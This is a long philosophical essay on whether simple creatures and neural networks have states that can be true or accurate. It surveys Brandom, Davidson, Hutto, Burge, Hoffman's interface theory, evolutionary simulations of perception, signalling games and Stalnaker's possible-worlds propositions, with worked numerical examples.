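To make a claim is to take on a commitment. Someone who says that a ball is red commits herself to its being coloured and not green, and other people may ask her how she knows. She can give a reason, and she can use her claim as a reason for something else. The parrot can do none of this. Its noise means nothing to it, although people can draw conclusions from the noise as they do from a measuring instrument. Brandom (2014) traces the idea to Kant, who held that we are responsible for our judgements. It follows, Brandom argues in *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, that nobody can have just one concept, because understanding a concept means knowing what follows from applying it and what rules it out.

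Sellars's story of a tie shop shows the difference between a response and a claim. John, who works there, can tell green ties from blue ones by looking. After the shop gets electric lights, he keeps calling ties green that turn out to be blue in daylight. He learns to say only that a tie "looks green" under the lights. He still responds as he normally does to green ties, but he no longer commits himself to the tie's being green. Sellars uses the story to argue that people must be able to say how things are before they can say how things look. The story also helps explain what the parrot lacks, since the parrot has a response but no claim it could withhold.

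Davidson holds that no concept is more central than truth, and that the content of a speaker's words depends partly on what causes them. On his account, it takes a second creature to settle what the first is responding to. Brandom instead starts with inference, and understands truth and representation through the role that claims play in reasoning. His account requires other people who can ask a speaker for her reasons.

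Suppose a trainer taught the parrot to say "coloured" after "red", and never to say "green" of something it had just called red. Brandom describes grasping a concept as a practical ability to tell what follows from what, and this parrot seems to have a little of that ability. Brandom could reply that it still does not treat anyone, including itself, as having got something wrong. But if treating something as wrong is another practical ability, training could presumably supply some of that too, and it would be hard to say when the responses had turned into commitments. The difference between a parrot and a speaker would then be real but gradual. Davidson accepts something like this about thought. Although he claims that its elements arise together, he sees a continuum of cases and little point in deciding exactly where thought begins.

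### Skilled activity and Hutto's dilemma

Davidson also concedes that it is not easy to say what a creature needs, beyond the ability to tell things apart, to have a concept. Adrian Cussins tries to fill this gap with nonconceptual content, a way of presenting the world that does not require the creature to have concepts. In one of his examples, a policeman stops him on his motorcycle in London and asks whether he knows how fast he was going. He knew his speed as a way of moving through the traffic, but not as a number of miles per hour that he could compare with the speed limit.

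Cussins thinks the content of skilled activity lies in how the world is present to someone acting in it. He thinks it is a mistake to explain the rider's knowledge by starting with truth and reference and asking which objects or facts the rider's internal states stand for. In his view, the distinction between a mind and an independent world comes later, as something a species or a child achieves.

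Hutto repeats Ronald Chrisley's example of what thought might be like before this distinction. An infant may be able to represent a glass in front of it, and its mother behind it when it hears her voice. But it cannot represent a glass behind it, because it cannot yet think of a glass as existing unseen. Gareth Evans held that anyone who can think that one thing has a certain property must be able to think the same of anything else she has a conception of. The infant fails this test, so it lacks the concepts we would use to describe its state, although the glass still appears to it in some way.

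Hutto agrees that content of this kind might explain how concepts develop, but he sees a dilemma. If we use truth and reference to explain the simpler content, we assume part of what we wanted to explain. If we leave them out, it is unclear whether the content can be correct or incorrect, and something that can be neither hardly seems to be content. He thinks Evans assumed too much by holding that perceptual experience is true or false before the perceiver makes any judgement, and that Cussins explains too little by appealing to experience alone.

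Hutto avoids the difficulty by separating correctness from truth. He keeps Millikan's standard for when a bee's dance is correct but rejects her claim that such a dance is true, and calls the result a modest version of her theory.

Hutto argues that only something with a proposition as its content can be true, and that propositions involve finer distinctions than a bee can make. He imagines a girl who believes that her homework is due on 21 March but does not know that this is the first day of spring. She accepts one description of the day and rejects the other, which is how we tell what she believes. A bee cannot accept one description of nectar and reject another. We say that a bee's dance is about nectar because nectar explains why bees dance. Likewise, a frog that snaps at a pellet has gone wrong, given what its snapping is for, but Hutto denies that it has mistaken the pellet for a fly.

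The argument makes it very plausible that bees and frogs do not have beliefs like Farah's. It is less convincing as an argument that their states are neither true nor false, because not everyone thinks propositions involve such fine distinctions. On one common account, a proposition is just a set of ways the world might be, so two descriptions that fit exactly the same situations express the same proposition. Papineau needs only propositions of this kind, and the bee dances that Hutto calls correct also fit some situations and not others. Hutto can reply that truth requires a capacity for judgement, but his opponents dispute this.

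### Basic minds without content

Hutto later gave up the idea that simple creatures have content, and developed his new position with Erik Myin in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013). *Why Radical Enactivism is not Radical Enough* (van den Herik, 2014) describes it as teleosemantics without the semantics. On this view, the behaviour of a creature with a basic mind can still be directed at things such as flies or nectar, in the sense that a history of interactions has shaped its body and brain to respond to them. But no state inside the creature presents the world as being a certain way, because content arrives only with public symbols.

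Hutto and Myin support this with what they call the hard problem of content. Scientists can observe that one thing varies with another, as the number of rings in a tree varies with its age. But the rings are not a claim about the tree's age, so they cannot be false. Anyone who attributes content to simple creatures must explain how such correlations produce states that are true or false, and Hutto and Myin think nobody has. In their view, natural selection does not explain this either, because it explains what a frog's response is for but does not make the response a description of anything. Hutto now accepts that there is no content without truth, and escapes his earlier dilemma by denying that simple minds need content.

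He then has to explain how creatures with no content gave rise to people who make true-or-false claims. Hutto and Glenda Satne proposed in *The Natural Origins of Content* (2015) that this happened through social life. Creatures already directed at the same things began to adjust their behaviour to one another, and developed shared customs and eventually public symbols. This is more of an outline than an explanation, because a custom can make a symbol acceptable to use in a situation without making it true there.

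Van den Herik accepts that basic minds have no content, but objects to the sharp line Hutto draws between them and minds with language. He thinks speaking is an extension of other social behaviour, and that its main function is to coordinate what people do, not to represent the world. If he is right, the arrival of language does not by itself explain where truth comes from.

Hutto's view has changed partly in terminology. In both versions, bees can go wrong but their dances are neither true nor false. But the change also matters to how we explain behaviour. Shea explains a rat's choice of route by how well its place cells represent its surroundings. Hutto and Myin can accept that the pattern of activity corresponds to the surroundings and that the rat does better because of this correspondence, but not that the rat took a wrong turning because the pattern misrepresented its surroundings.

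### Detecting an error without the concept of error

Krystyna Bielecka and Marcin Miłkowski argue that an error can exist for a creature without language, and not only from someone else's point of view, if the creature has a mechanism for detecting it. The mechanism checks one internal state against another, since it cannot compare a state directly with the world. Suppose that a rat's memory indicates a wall on its left and its whiskers meet nothing there. If the conflict makes the rat slow down, explore and revise its memory, the rat has registered a problem without having the concepts of truth or belief. The prediction errors that Buckner discusses work in much the same way.

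Davidson would not be satisfied with this. In a passage that Couto quotes, he compares toilet training a child or a dog to fixing a bathtub so that it will not overflow. Correction improves what the child or dog tends to do, but does not teach it that its earlier behaviour was incorrect. The rat differs from the bathtub in that somebody else has to notice when a bathtub is faulty. A more serious problem is that the mechanism detects only inconsistency. A conflict between two states does not show which of them is wrong, and two states that agree may both be wrong. The mechanism also does not explain why the memory was about a wall in the first place.

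A simpler objection is that Davidson confuses having a belief with reflecting on it. The fact that beliefs can be false does not imply that a believer must know they can be. Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, distinguishes several things that "the concept of belief" might mean, and argues that Davidson's reasoning fails on each. One is the ability that psychologists test by asking children what someone with a false belief will do. Hutto notes that most three-year-olds have difficulty with this test, yet they say many things that are plainly true or false. Another is a much weaker grasp of the fact that things are as they are whatever one thinks. Three-year-olds may well have this, but it is less obvious that having it requires language.

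Davidson replies that a state must have its content for the creature as well as for us. An animal might seek sun and avoid shade, but so could a simple machine. Before we say the animal believes the sun is shining, we should ask for evidence that it understands what it is for the sun to shine, which requires many other beliefs. This is a good reason to demand a lot of connected knowledge about the sun. But knowing about the sun is different from knowing about beliefs, and an animal might have many connected expectations without thinking of them as expectations.

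### Silent classifiers and networks that write

On Davidson's view, the mushroom network is like the earthworm, and state R was a mistake about the 300 edible mushrooms on wet ground only from the point of view of the people who wanted to detect poison. On Brandom's view, even the printed word "poisonous" is like the parrot's noise. The network never prints both "poisonous" and "edible" because its programmers set a cut-off between the two words, not because it treats them as incompatible, and it draws no conclusions from either. A program that printed "unsure" for outputs close to the cut-off would look a little like John in the tie shop, although it could not give John's reason for holding back.

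Cussins's account doesn't seem to apply to R, because the network engages in no skilled activity. On Hutto's earlier view, R could be correct or incorrect without being true or false, if training can give R a function as natural selection gives one to a bee's dance. On his later view, R has no content, and it is doubtful that a network that never acts is directed at anything.

A network that produces sentences is a harder case. Davidson discusses such machines in an essay on Alan Turing's test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer, both hidden, and tries to tell which is which. If the computer's replies are grammatical and make sense together, Davidson accepts that thought must be responsible for them, but it might be the thought of a programmer who understood the words and gave the machine rules for combining them. The interrogator cannot tell from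 the replies alone whether the machine thinks, because they do not show how its words are connected with things in the world. Davidson suggests letting the interrogator watch the machine interact with its surroundings. He does not doubt that someone could in principle build a thinking machine.

Brandom attaches more importance to the connections between sentences. A network that could say what followed from its statements, give reasons for them and withdraw them when challenged would do much of what the parrot cannot. It would still be unclear whether the network was taking on commitments or only producing the words of someone who does. On Hutto's later view, the network's sentences can be true or false because they belong to a public language, even if the network means nothing by them.

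## Whether useful representations are also accurate

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), the philosopher Tyler Burge argues that perception has its own standard, accuracy, which depends on neither language nor usefulness. He thinks Davidson requires too much of a creature before its states can be right or wrong, while Dretske and Millikan require too little. In his view, an animal can see things accurately or inaccurately even if it cannot think about the difference between appearance and reality, but the way its perceptions help it survive doesn't explain what makes them accurate.

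Accuracy and usefulness might usually go together, even if they are different. Several researchers have tried to settle this with mathematical models of evolution and reached conflicting conclusions.

### Perceiving and merely registering

Burge distinguishes perceiving something from merely registering a stimulus. Graham (2014), in *The Function of Perception*, explains that a state merely registers a stimulus if it varies with the stimulus in a law-like way and has the biological function of doing so. Bacteria respond to light, oxygen and magnetic fields in this way, which helps them survive. Burge accepts an account like Dretske's for such states but denies that bacteria perceive anything.

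For Burge, perception begins with perceptual constancy, the ability to represent something as the same when the stimulus changes. Vicente, in *Burge on representation and biological function*, gives the example of someone who still sees an object as blue when the light becomes brighter or dimmer. A round plate on a table also still looks round, even though it sends an oval pattern of light to the eye. An oval plate seen face on could send the same pattern, so the visual system has to infer which cause is more likely, and it will sometimes be wrong.

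Burge thinks psychologists need the concept of accuracy because they want to explain how the visual system gets from a pattern of light to a representation of a plate, and why the result is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. By contrast, we can fully explain a bacterium's response to light by what the light does to the bacterium and how the response benefits it. Burge does not think perceptions have propositions as their contents, so whether this kind of accuracy is a form of truth is a further question.

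### The root mismatch

Burge holds that there is a "root mismatch" between representing accurately and succeeding biologically. Biological functions are practical contributions to survival and reproduction. Accuracy is a relation between a representation and what it represents, and by itself it does not help an animal survive or reproduce. Selection can favour a predator detector only because of what the detector makes the animal do. Burge concludes that the detector's biological function is to start the animal running, and that detecting the predator is not in itself a biological function.

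Burge supports this with an imaginary rabbit-like creature that has a mechanism that often signals danger when there is none. Every alarm makes the creature run, which keeps it strong and agile, so it is more likely to escape when a predator does come. A false alarm therefore misrepresents the creature's surroundings but still helps it avoid predators. He argues that if the mechanism can be in error without any biological failure, error is not a kind of biological failure.

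Graham thinks this argument falsely assumes that an effect can be a biological function only if it promotes survival or reproduction in itself. If that were true, pumping blood would not be a function of the heart, because moving a liquid around helps an animal only if the liquid carries something it needs. Graham's main example is a polar bear's white fur. The fur matches the snow, which hides the bear from its prey and so helps it eat. Matching the snow is not a benefit in itself, but it is a function of the fur because it helps explain how bears survive. Accuracy can be a function of perception for the same reason. If the rabbit-like creature represented a predator in the wrong place, it might run straight towards the predator, however fit it was.

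Graham replies that the mechanism in the example has two functions. A false alarm fulfils the function of making the creature exercise, but not the function of representing danger accurately. Papineau said much the same about false beliefs that boost people's confidence.

Vicente also thinks the mechanism has two functions, but for a different reason. He grants that selection acts only on what a state makes an animal do, but argues, following Dretske, that it can still create two functions at once. Suppose a state usually occurs when something nearby changes suddenly, and it makes the animal flee. If selection preserves the state because fleeing helps, the state acquires the functions of both causing flight and indicating sudden changes. In the same way, a temperature detector acquires the function of indicating temperature when someone builds it into a thermostat. Vicente adds that Burge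 cannot easily reject this, because he already accepts that merely registering a stimulus can be a biological function, and registering is no more useful in itself than accuracy is.

A function is usually defined as an effect that selection favoured. Vicente's version requires him to allow functions that do not fit this definition. Graham can keep the usual definition, because he counts accuracy among the things that helped the animal's ancestors.

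These replies make it plausible that accuracy can be a biological function. They do not show that being accurate is just fulfilling a function, and Graham does not claim that it is. He describes a creature that can no longer move, has no predators and feeds like a plant. Its perceptions could still be accurate, although they are no longer useful to it. Like Churchland, Graham uses accuracy to explain success, so he cannot define accuracy as usefulness.

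### A science of perception without truth

The psychologist Rainer Mausfeld draws the opposite conclusion from the science of perception. He thinks truth and accuracy are concepts for everyday conversation and philosophy, and should not be used to explain how perception works. A theory of perception should describe the internal principles by which the visual system produces percepts from patterns of light. The system has its own basic categories, such as that of an object, and patterns of light trigger these categories but do not supply them. Mausfeld agrees with Kant that the senses do not deceive us, because they make no judgements, and he holds that only a whole person can be mistaken. Biologists explain the organs below the neck without asking whether they correspond to the world, and he sees no reason to treat the visual system differently.

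In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of the same length look unequal because the fins at their ends point in different directions. A complete description of how the visual system produces this result would not have to mention that the result is wrong, which supports Mausfeld. But if we ask why the visual system compensates for changes in the light when it produces a percept of colour, the obvious answer is that surfaces usually keep their colours when the light changes, which is a fact about the outside world. Mausfeld allows questions about how perception relates to regularities in the environment, but he assigns them to a different level of analysis. He and Burge therefore disagree partly about which questions a theory of perception has to answer.

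### The Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem

Mausfeld set out this view in response to the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman, who thinks it makes sense to ask whether perception shows us the world as it is, and answers that it does not. Hoffman compares perception to a computer desktop. Two files may appear in the same folder although the computer stores them in different places, and the folder is useful because it hides such details. According to Hoffman's interface theory of perception, the objects we see, and even space and time, are useful fictions of this kind.

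*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021), by Chetan Prakash, Hoffman and colleagues, supports the theory with a theorem comparing two ways of acting on uncertain evidence. Both start from the probabilities of different states of the world. The "truth" strategy picks the most likely state and acts as if it were the actual one. The "fitness-only" strategy chooses the action with the highest expected payoff, averaging over all the possible states according to their probabilities. According to the theorem, the fitness-only strategy does consistently better, and its advantage grows as the number of possible percepts increases.

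Suppose that an animal has to choose between two fruits. Fruit B is certainly worth 3. Fruit A could be in any of three states, with these invented probabilities and payoffs:

| State of fruit A | Probability | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ripe | 40% | 5 |
| Rotten | 30% | 0 |
| Hollow | 30% | 0 |

The most likely state of fruit A is ripe, so an agent using the truth strategy treats A as worth 5 and takes it. The average payoff from A is 0.4 × 5, or 2. An agent using the fitness-only strategy calculates this average before choosing, compares it with the 3 it would get from B, and takes B. Over 100 such choices, the agent using the truth strategy would get about 200 and the agent using the fitness-only strategy would get 300.

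Both strategies use the same probabilities, and the fitness-only strategy needs them to be accurate. If fruit A were nearly always ripe, an animal that used the figures in the table would keep choosing B and miss the better fruit. The truth strategy does worse because it ignores most of the information it has, including the fact that fruit A is probably not ripe. An animal could care about truth without ignoring that information. It could represent all three probabilities accurately, use them to compare the fruits, and choose B.

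The result also depends on how we count states. If we treat rotten and hollow as a single state, "worthless", its probability is 60 per cent, so the truth strategy picks that state and takes fruit B, even though the fruit and the evidence are the same as before. The theorem is still correct about the strategies it compares, and its result is expected, because no strategy can have a higher expected payoff than one that maximises expected payoff. But it gives little support to the idea that evolution keeps us from perceiving the world as it is, because the winning strategy depends on information about the world.

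### Accurate about what?

Before the theorem, Hoffman and others had used computer simulations to argue that selection favours interfaces. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, explain the idea with an imaginary frog whose eggs hatch best in pools with a middling level of salt. A frog with accurate percepts would perceive very fresh and very salty water differently, while a frog with an interface would perceive them as the same, because its eggs do equally badly in both. In the simulations, agents with interfaces consistently drove those with accurate percepts to near extinction.

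The philosopher Jonathan Cohen objects that the interface is accurate too. In a message published in Leiter Reports' *Evolution does not select for veridical perception*, he argues that the simulations compare two strategies that each represent something accurately, one the resource (here salt) and the other its payoff. The second strategy wins because the game is designed so that resource and payoff diverge and only payoffs are rewarded. The same objection can be made to the theorem, since the fitness-only animal is right that fruit A is worth 2 on average.

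Whether this frog's eggs would hatch in a certain pool does not depend on how the pool looks to the frog. This counts against a reply Hoffman could make, that payoffs are not part of an objective world because they depend on the animal. The interface doesn't misrepresent the salt either. It fails to distinguish very fresh water from very salty water, but it does not present one as the other. Hoffman's argument is left with a possibility that a reader raises in a comment on the same page, that our percepts accurately represent something other than what we usually think they do. For example, we might think we see how salty a pool is when we actually see how good it is for us.

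A percept that helped an animal *because* it was false would be better evidence for Hoffman's view. In an example from Christopher Peacocke, an animal sees a predator that is 30 feet away as only 20 feet away, and is more likely to survive as a result. One reply, based on an article by Christopher Stephens, is that this works only if the error is confined to predators. If everything looked nearer than it was, the animal would also underestimate how hard its food was to reach. An inaccurate percept may therefore be useful only while the animal uses it for very few things.

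### A frog with several goals

Berke and colleagues point out that the earlier simulations gave each agent only one goal. Their frog also eats fly larvae, and the most nutritious larvae live in fresh water. An interface that treats very fresh and very salty pools alike does not help the frog find them.

Suppose there are 11 levels of salt, and the frog has only two percepts, red and green. Its payoffs for laying eggs at levels 1 to 11 are 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0. Berke and colleagues use these figures to illustrate such a curve; the other payoffs are invented. Hunting larvae is worth 20 at level 1 and 2 less at each level after that. Using salty water to get rid of parasites is worth 0 at level 1 and 2 more at each level after that.

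The interface frog sees levels 4 to 8 as green and all others as red. The ordered frog sees levels 1 to 5 as red and levels 6 to 11 as green. Both frogs know their current goal and go to a pool of whichever colour is better for that goal on average. The table gives their average payoffs.

| Goal | Interface frog | Ordered frog |
|---|---|---|
| Laying eggs | 17.6 | 11 |
| Finding larvae | 10 | 16 |
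| Removing parasites | 10 | 15 |
| Average of the three | 12.5 | 14 |

The interface frog is much better than the ordered frog at laying eggs. But for each of the other goals, the pools it sees as red and those it sees as green are equally good on average, so its percepts don't help it choose. The ordered frog does better overall, though it is not especially good at laying eggs.

Berke and colleagues' simulations were similar but excluded payoffs that only rise or only fall, because an interface tuned to such payoffs is automatically ordered. Each simulation began with 1,000 agents. Each agent had a randomly chosen colour, red or green, for each of 11 resources, and these colours stayed the same whatever the agent's goal. In each of 100 rounds, the agents received a goal and a choice of 2 to 11 resources. Each agent worked out which colour had the higher expected payoff and took a resource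 of that colour. Agents that earned more tended to have more offspring, which inherited their colours, though each colour had a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing.

Berke and colleagues called an agent's colours veridical if all the red resources came before all the green ones, or the other way round. Only about 1 per cent of the 2,048 possible arrangements were veridical. For each number of goals, they ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations each.

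| Number of goals | Simulations in which the commonest arrangement became veridical |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | More than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

Accuracy can be an advantage even for creatures with few goals, if those goals differ enough. The first simulations may have required hundreds of goals because the goals were random, so many of them were alike. In a second set of simulations, where agents had just two goals, veridical arrangements won only about 10 per cent of the time when the payoffs for the two were almost identical. They won 91 per cent of the time when the payoffs overlapped by about half, and every time when the overlap was only about a tenth.

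The argument works only if percepts stay the same when goals change. A frog whose pools looked different when it was hungry could have a separate interface for each goal. Berke and colleagues think that goals and beliefs have little effect on human vision. The Müller-Lyer lines, for example, still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. But Berke and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists disagree about this, and they draw their conclusion only on the condition that they are right about it. They also note that a creature that could perceive more dimensions than it had goals might devote a dimension to each goal, and that interface theory may be right about animals with very few goals, such as a dung beetle that may have only one use for its ball of dung.

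Their definition of "veridical" is also undemanding. With 2,000 goals, 82 per cent of the agents in the final generation had five resources of one colour and six of the other. Such an agent can tell only which half of the range a resource is in. Its percepts preserve some of the real order of the resources, but they fall far short of representing the world as it is.

### Which differences are worth preserving

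Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, a preprint from 2026, works out mathematically which differences a set of percepts should preserve. In his model, the world has a limited number of states. An encoding assigns a percept to each state and does not change from task to task. Each task gives every state a value, and the agent has to estimate that value from the percept alone. The importance of telling two states apart is then:

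σ²(w₁, w₂) = average over tasks of (f(w₁) − f(w₂))²

Here w₁ and w₂ are the two states, f(w) is the value of state w for a given task, and the average gives more weight to more common or more important tasks. For example, salt levels 1 and 11 are both worth 0 for laying eggs. If that is the frog's only task, σ² is 0 and the frog loses nothing by having the same percept for both. But suppose it spends half its time hunting larvae, for which the two levels are worth 20 and 0. Then σ² is ½ × 0² + ½ × 20², or 200. If both levels look the same to the frog and are equally common, its best estimate of their value for hunting is 10, which is off by 10 every time.

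Dalla Riva proves that an encoding allows error-free estimates if and only if it gives different percepts to the two states in every pair with a σ² above 0. Such an encoding, which he calls ecologically veridical, is faithful to the world only as far as the agent's tasks require, so two species in the same forest may need quite different encodings. Adding a task can make more differences important, but it can't make any unimportant. If there are too few percepts to preserve every important difference, the best encoding merges the states whose confusion causes the least error.

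Finding better water can be one of the tasks. Dalla Riva reports that the psychologist Barton Anderson pointed out that an animal can learn from an interface that something is wrong, but not in which direction. A frog that sees only that its pool is bad for eggs does not know whether to look for fresher or saltier water.

Dalla Riva's model helps to explain why the earlier results conflict. The ordered frog was worse at laying eggs only because it had just two percepts. With 11, it could distinguish every level of salt and choose level 6 whenever it wanted to lay eggs. So an accurate encoding doesn't handicap a creature with a single goal if it has enough percepts. Berke and colleagues' agents could not be fully accurate, because two colours cannot distinguish 11 resources. Selection led them to the best division they could make with two colours.

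Dalla Riva proves that, under certain assumptions, selection brings a population close to the best encoding that mutations can reach, which may not be the best one possible. He also ran simulations in which agents had enough percepts to distinguish all 11 states. About 63 per cent of agents came to distinguish them all with one type of task, but only about 1 per cent did with another. The populations with the fewest fully accurate agents made the smallest errors on average, because their tasks gave some states almost the same value, so confusing those states added little error. We therefore can't infer from a creature's good performance that it represents the world accurately.

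The mushroom network's shortcut can be explained in the same way. State R does not distinguish poisonous mushrooms on wet ground from edible ones on wet ground. In Dalla Riva's model, the cost of merging two states is σ² multiplied by the product of their probabilities and divided by the sum of their probabilities. The labels are 1 and 0, so σ² is 1. In the first forest, 47.5 per cent of the mushrooms are poisonous ones on wet ground and 2.5 per cent are edible ones on wet ground, which gives:

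0.475 × 0.025 / 0.5 ≈ 0.024

In the second forest, where the shares are 40 and 30 per cent, the loss is about 0.17, seven times as much. Training on photographs from the first forest therefore put little pressure on the network to learn the difference. Dalla Riva's account of the best encoding applies however a system arrives at it, but natural selection is the only process he proves tends towards it. We have to look at experiments on trained networks to find out what training does.

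Berke and colleagues, like Dalla Riva, assume that a given state always produces the same percept. Their models therefore leave out cases where an agent can usually tell two states apart but sometimes mistakes one for the other. An agent in these models can mistake an oval plate for a round one, the kind of error Burge has in mind, only if the two plates always look alike to it.

### Where categories have their boundaries

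Signalling games are another way to study how useful categories relate to the world. In the simplest kind, introduced by the philosopher David Lewis, a sender observes a state of the world and sends a signal to a receiver, who cannot see the state and acts on the signal. Both benefit if the action suits the state. The signals mean nothing at first, but they can acquire a use as the players learn or evolve. Like Millikan's producers and consumers, the players may be two animals or two parts of one animal.

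The linguist Gerhard Jäger and the philosopher Cailin O'Connor have studied games in which some states are more alike than others, and an action that nearly suits the state still earns some reward. Suppose mushrooms come in sizes 1 to 10, all equally common, and the sender has only two signals. The receiver guesses the size, and both players earn less the further the guess is from the true size. The table gives the average distance between the true size and the receiver's best guess for several ways of using the signals.

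| How the sender uses the signals | Average distance |
|---|---|
| The same signal for every size | 2.5 |
| One signal for odd sizes, one for even sizes | 2.4 |
| One signal for 1–8, one for 9–10 | 1.7 |
| One signal for 1–5, one for 6–10 | 1.2 |

The best division of the sizes is 1–5 and 6–10. Dividing them into odd and even is almost useless, because sizes with the same signal have little in common. Jäger showed that, under fairly general assumptions, evolution in such games leads to categories without gaps, so if sizes 2 and 4 belong to a category, size 3 does too. The division into five and six resources in Berke and colleagues' simulations is much the same result.

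However, the boundary falls between sizes 5 and 6 because the players have two signals and all the sizes matter equally, not because mushrooms change there. Suppose instead that sizes 9 and 10 are poisonous, the others are safe to eat, and nothing else about size matters. The best division is 1–8 and 9–10, which lets the receiver eat every safe mushroom and no poisonous ones. If the players kept the old division, a receiver that avoided everything in the 6–10 category would waste sizes 6, 7 and 8, and one that ate everything in it would be poisoned by sizes 9 and 10. If sizes 1 and 10 were poisonous instead, the best category for them would have a gap from 2 to 9, like the interface frog's category of bad pools.

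O'Connor concludes that creatures evolve to put things in the same category when similar actions towards them have similar results. These categories need not match similarities that exist apart from the creature's needs. A size 8 mushroom is closer to size 9 than to size 1, but the useful division groups it with size 1. The two signals would make a poor map of size by Churchland's standard, but the division does not make either of them false. Although the payoffs determine the categories, each mushroom's size determines which category it belongs to, and the signal for 9–10 never occurs for a smaller mushroom.

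This changes if the sender can misjudge a mushroom's size. Suppose it gets the size right 80 per cent of the time, one size too small 10 per cent of the time and one size too large 10 per cent of the time. Eating a poisonous mushroom reduces the payoff by 20, and rejecting a safe one reduces it by 1. The sender could warn whenever a mushroom seems to be size 9 or more or, more cautiously, size 8 or more. The figures below are for ten mushrooms, one of each size.

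| Sender warns from an apparent size of | Average total cost | Warnings that are for poisonous mushrooms |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.1 | 95% |
| 8 | 1.0 | 67% |

The cautious sender does better even though more of its warnings are false alarms, as Nesse's smoke detector principle predicts. But it judges size just as accurately as before, and only its threshold for sending a warning has changed. An animal can therefore benefit from false alarms without seeing anything as bigger or nearer than it is.

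## Whether sorting something correctly is already a matter of truth

A signal for large mushrooms is right only if the mushroom is large, whatever payoffs set the boundaries of the category. Many philosophers would say that this is all there is to being true. Suppose that state R in the mushroom network meant *poisonous*. R would then be correct exactly when the mushroom was poisonous, which is also when the sentence "This mushroom is poisonous" is true. It is therefore hard to see what Churchland, Crane, or Hutto in his earlier work, deny when they say that such states can be correct or accurate but not true.

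The objection is especially awkward for Churchland because of his standard for a single activation. On that standard, a vector in Mary's region of the face network's space succeeds if the face that caused it is Mary's. The vector assigns a particular thing, the face, to a type, just as the statement "This is Mary" does. Churchland even calls such a failure an error of "perceptual judgment".

Churchland denies only that these states have truth as the logician Alfred Tarski understood it. Tarski defined truth for the sentences of formal languages, starting from their smallest parts. A simple sentence is true if the thing it names satisfies its predicate, its negation is true if the simple sentence is not, and the truth of longer sentences is defined in the same way from their parts. An activation vector has no names or predicates from which such a definition could start. Churchland may therefore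 be right about Tarski's notion even if activation vectors are true in some less demanding sense.

The objection is weaker against his standard for a whole space. Success there comes in degrees, and Guarini and colleagues noted that different arrangements of the same faces can apparently succeed equally. But such arrangements need not contradict each other as rival theories do. One network might group faces by their jaws and another by their eyebrows, and both groupings might be correct about the similarities they capture.

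### Propositions without parts

The strength of the objection depends on what a proposition is. In *Assertion Revisited*, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker starts from the idea that to represent something is to divide the ways things might be into those that fit and those that don't. He models a proposition as the set of possible situations that fit. The table shows how two candidate contents for R divide four situations.

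| Situation | Fits *poisonous* | Fits *wet ground* |
|---|---|---|
| Poisonous mushroom on wet ground | Yes | Yes |
| Poisonous mushroom on dry ground | Yes | No |
| Edible mushroom on wet ground | No | Yes |
| Edible mushroom on dry ground | No | No |

Each column picks out a proposition in Stalnaker's sense. Any correctness condition divides situations in this way, so anything with a correctness condition has a proposition as its content, whether it is a sentence, a map or a pattern of activity.

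The rest of the argument comes from minimalism about truth, which holds that there is nothing more to truth than the principle that the proposition that p is true if and only if p. An early version of this view is Ramsey's remark that calling a statement true adds nothing to making it. On this view, if R's content is the proposition that the mushroom is poisonous, and the mushroom is poisonous, then R's content is true and nothing more is needed. Saying that R was correct but not true would be a contradiction.

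Both halves of the argument are necessary. A minimalist could hold that only sentences and beliefs have propositional content, and then minimalism would imply nothing about R.

Stalnaker also explains how a state could have such a content without depending on language. In *Mental Content and Linguistic Form* (1990), he suggests that a state represents that P if and only if it would carry the information that P under normal conditions. Misrepresentation then results from abnormal conditions in the environment or in the creature. Empirical research has to determine which conditions count as normal.

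Stalnaker uses an example to show that a belief need not take the form of a sentence. Angus is in Edinburgh and wants to go to either London or Liverpool, whichever is closer. He goes to Liverpool, and if asked whether Edinburgh is closer to Liverpool than to London, he says yes without hesitation. Suppose that Angus stores this information in a mental map that is nothing like a sentence. Stalnaker thinks that Angus still believes that Edinburgh is closer to Liverpool. If so, Churchland cannot conclude that brains rarely use propositions just because their activity looks more like a map than a sentence.

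The blog post *Content as Possible Worlds* (2008) points out that this approach also accounts for partial understanding, and quotes Stalnaker's example of a child who says that his daddy is a doctor. The child can tell some situations in which this is true from some in which it is not, and his understanding grows as he learns to do so across a wider range. The mushroom network might likewise have a partial grasp of poison, but it might equally have a grasp of wet ground. In a forest where all the poisonous mushrooms grew on wet ground and all the edible ones on dry, only the situations in the top and bottom rows of the table would occur, and the two contents would divide them in the same way.

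Stalnaker's view has a problem, which is clearest in mathematics. All mathematical truths hold in every possible situation, so on this view they all express the same proposition. Yet someone can believe that 17 is a prime number without believing that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. *Attitudes, the Pragmatic Theory* (Yablo 2011) describes this as a dilemma. If beliefs get their contents from the conditions they vary with, the contents must be coarse, because a belief that varies with one condition also varies with any condition that necessarily goes with it. But our judgements about particular believers suggest that contents are extremely fine. For example, it seems possible to believe that the Pope will arrive in a fortnight without believing that he will arrive in a couple of weeks.

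Stalnaker replies that what such people lack is often information about words and symbols. He imagines a community that counts in base eight, where a child says "twenty-six times one hundred equals twenty-six hundred". In our notation this is 22 × 64 = 1,408, but it would be odd to say that the child believes that 22 times 64 is 1,408. His belief seems to be partly about his own way of writing numbers. Whether or not this reply works for mathematics, the difficulty hardly affects a bee or a classifier, since neither has mathematical beliefs. Stalnaker's propositions are most plausible as the contents of the simple sorting states in dispute here.

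### What structure adds

An opponent can accept all this and object that "proposition" now means very little. Kalpokas acknowledges that whether a content is propositional depends on what we take propositions to be. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp (2018) warns in *Why Maps are Not Propositional* that if every representation that can be true counts as propositional, it becomes trivial to ask whether maps do. Sentences, maps and pictures would still work differently, and we would have to ask the same questions in other words.

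Many philosophers therefore think of propositions as having parts arranged in a certain way. *Bob loves Mary* and *Mary loves Bob* have the same parts but are different propositions. The basic arrangement is predication, in which a thinker picks something out and characterises it.

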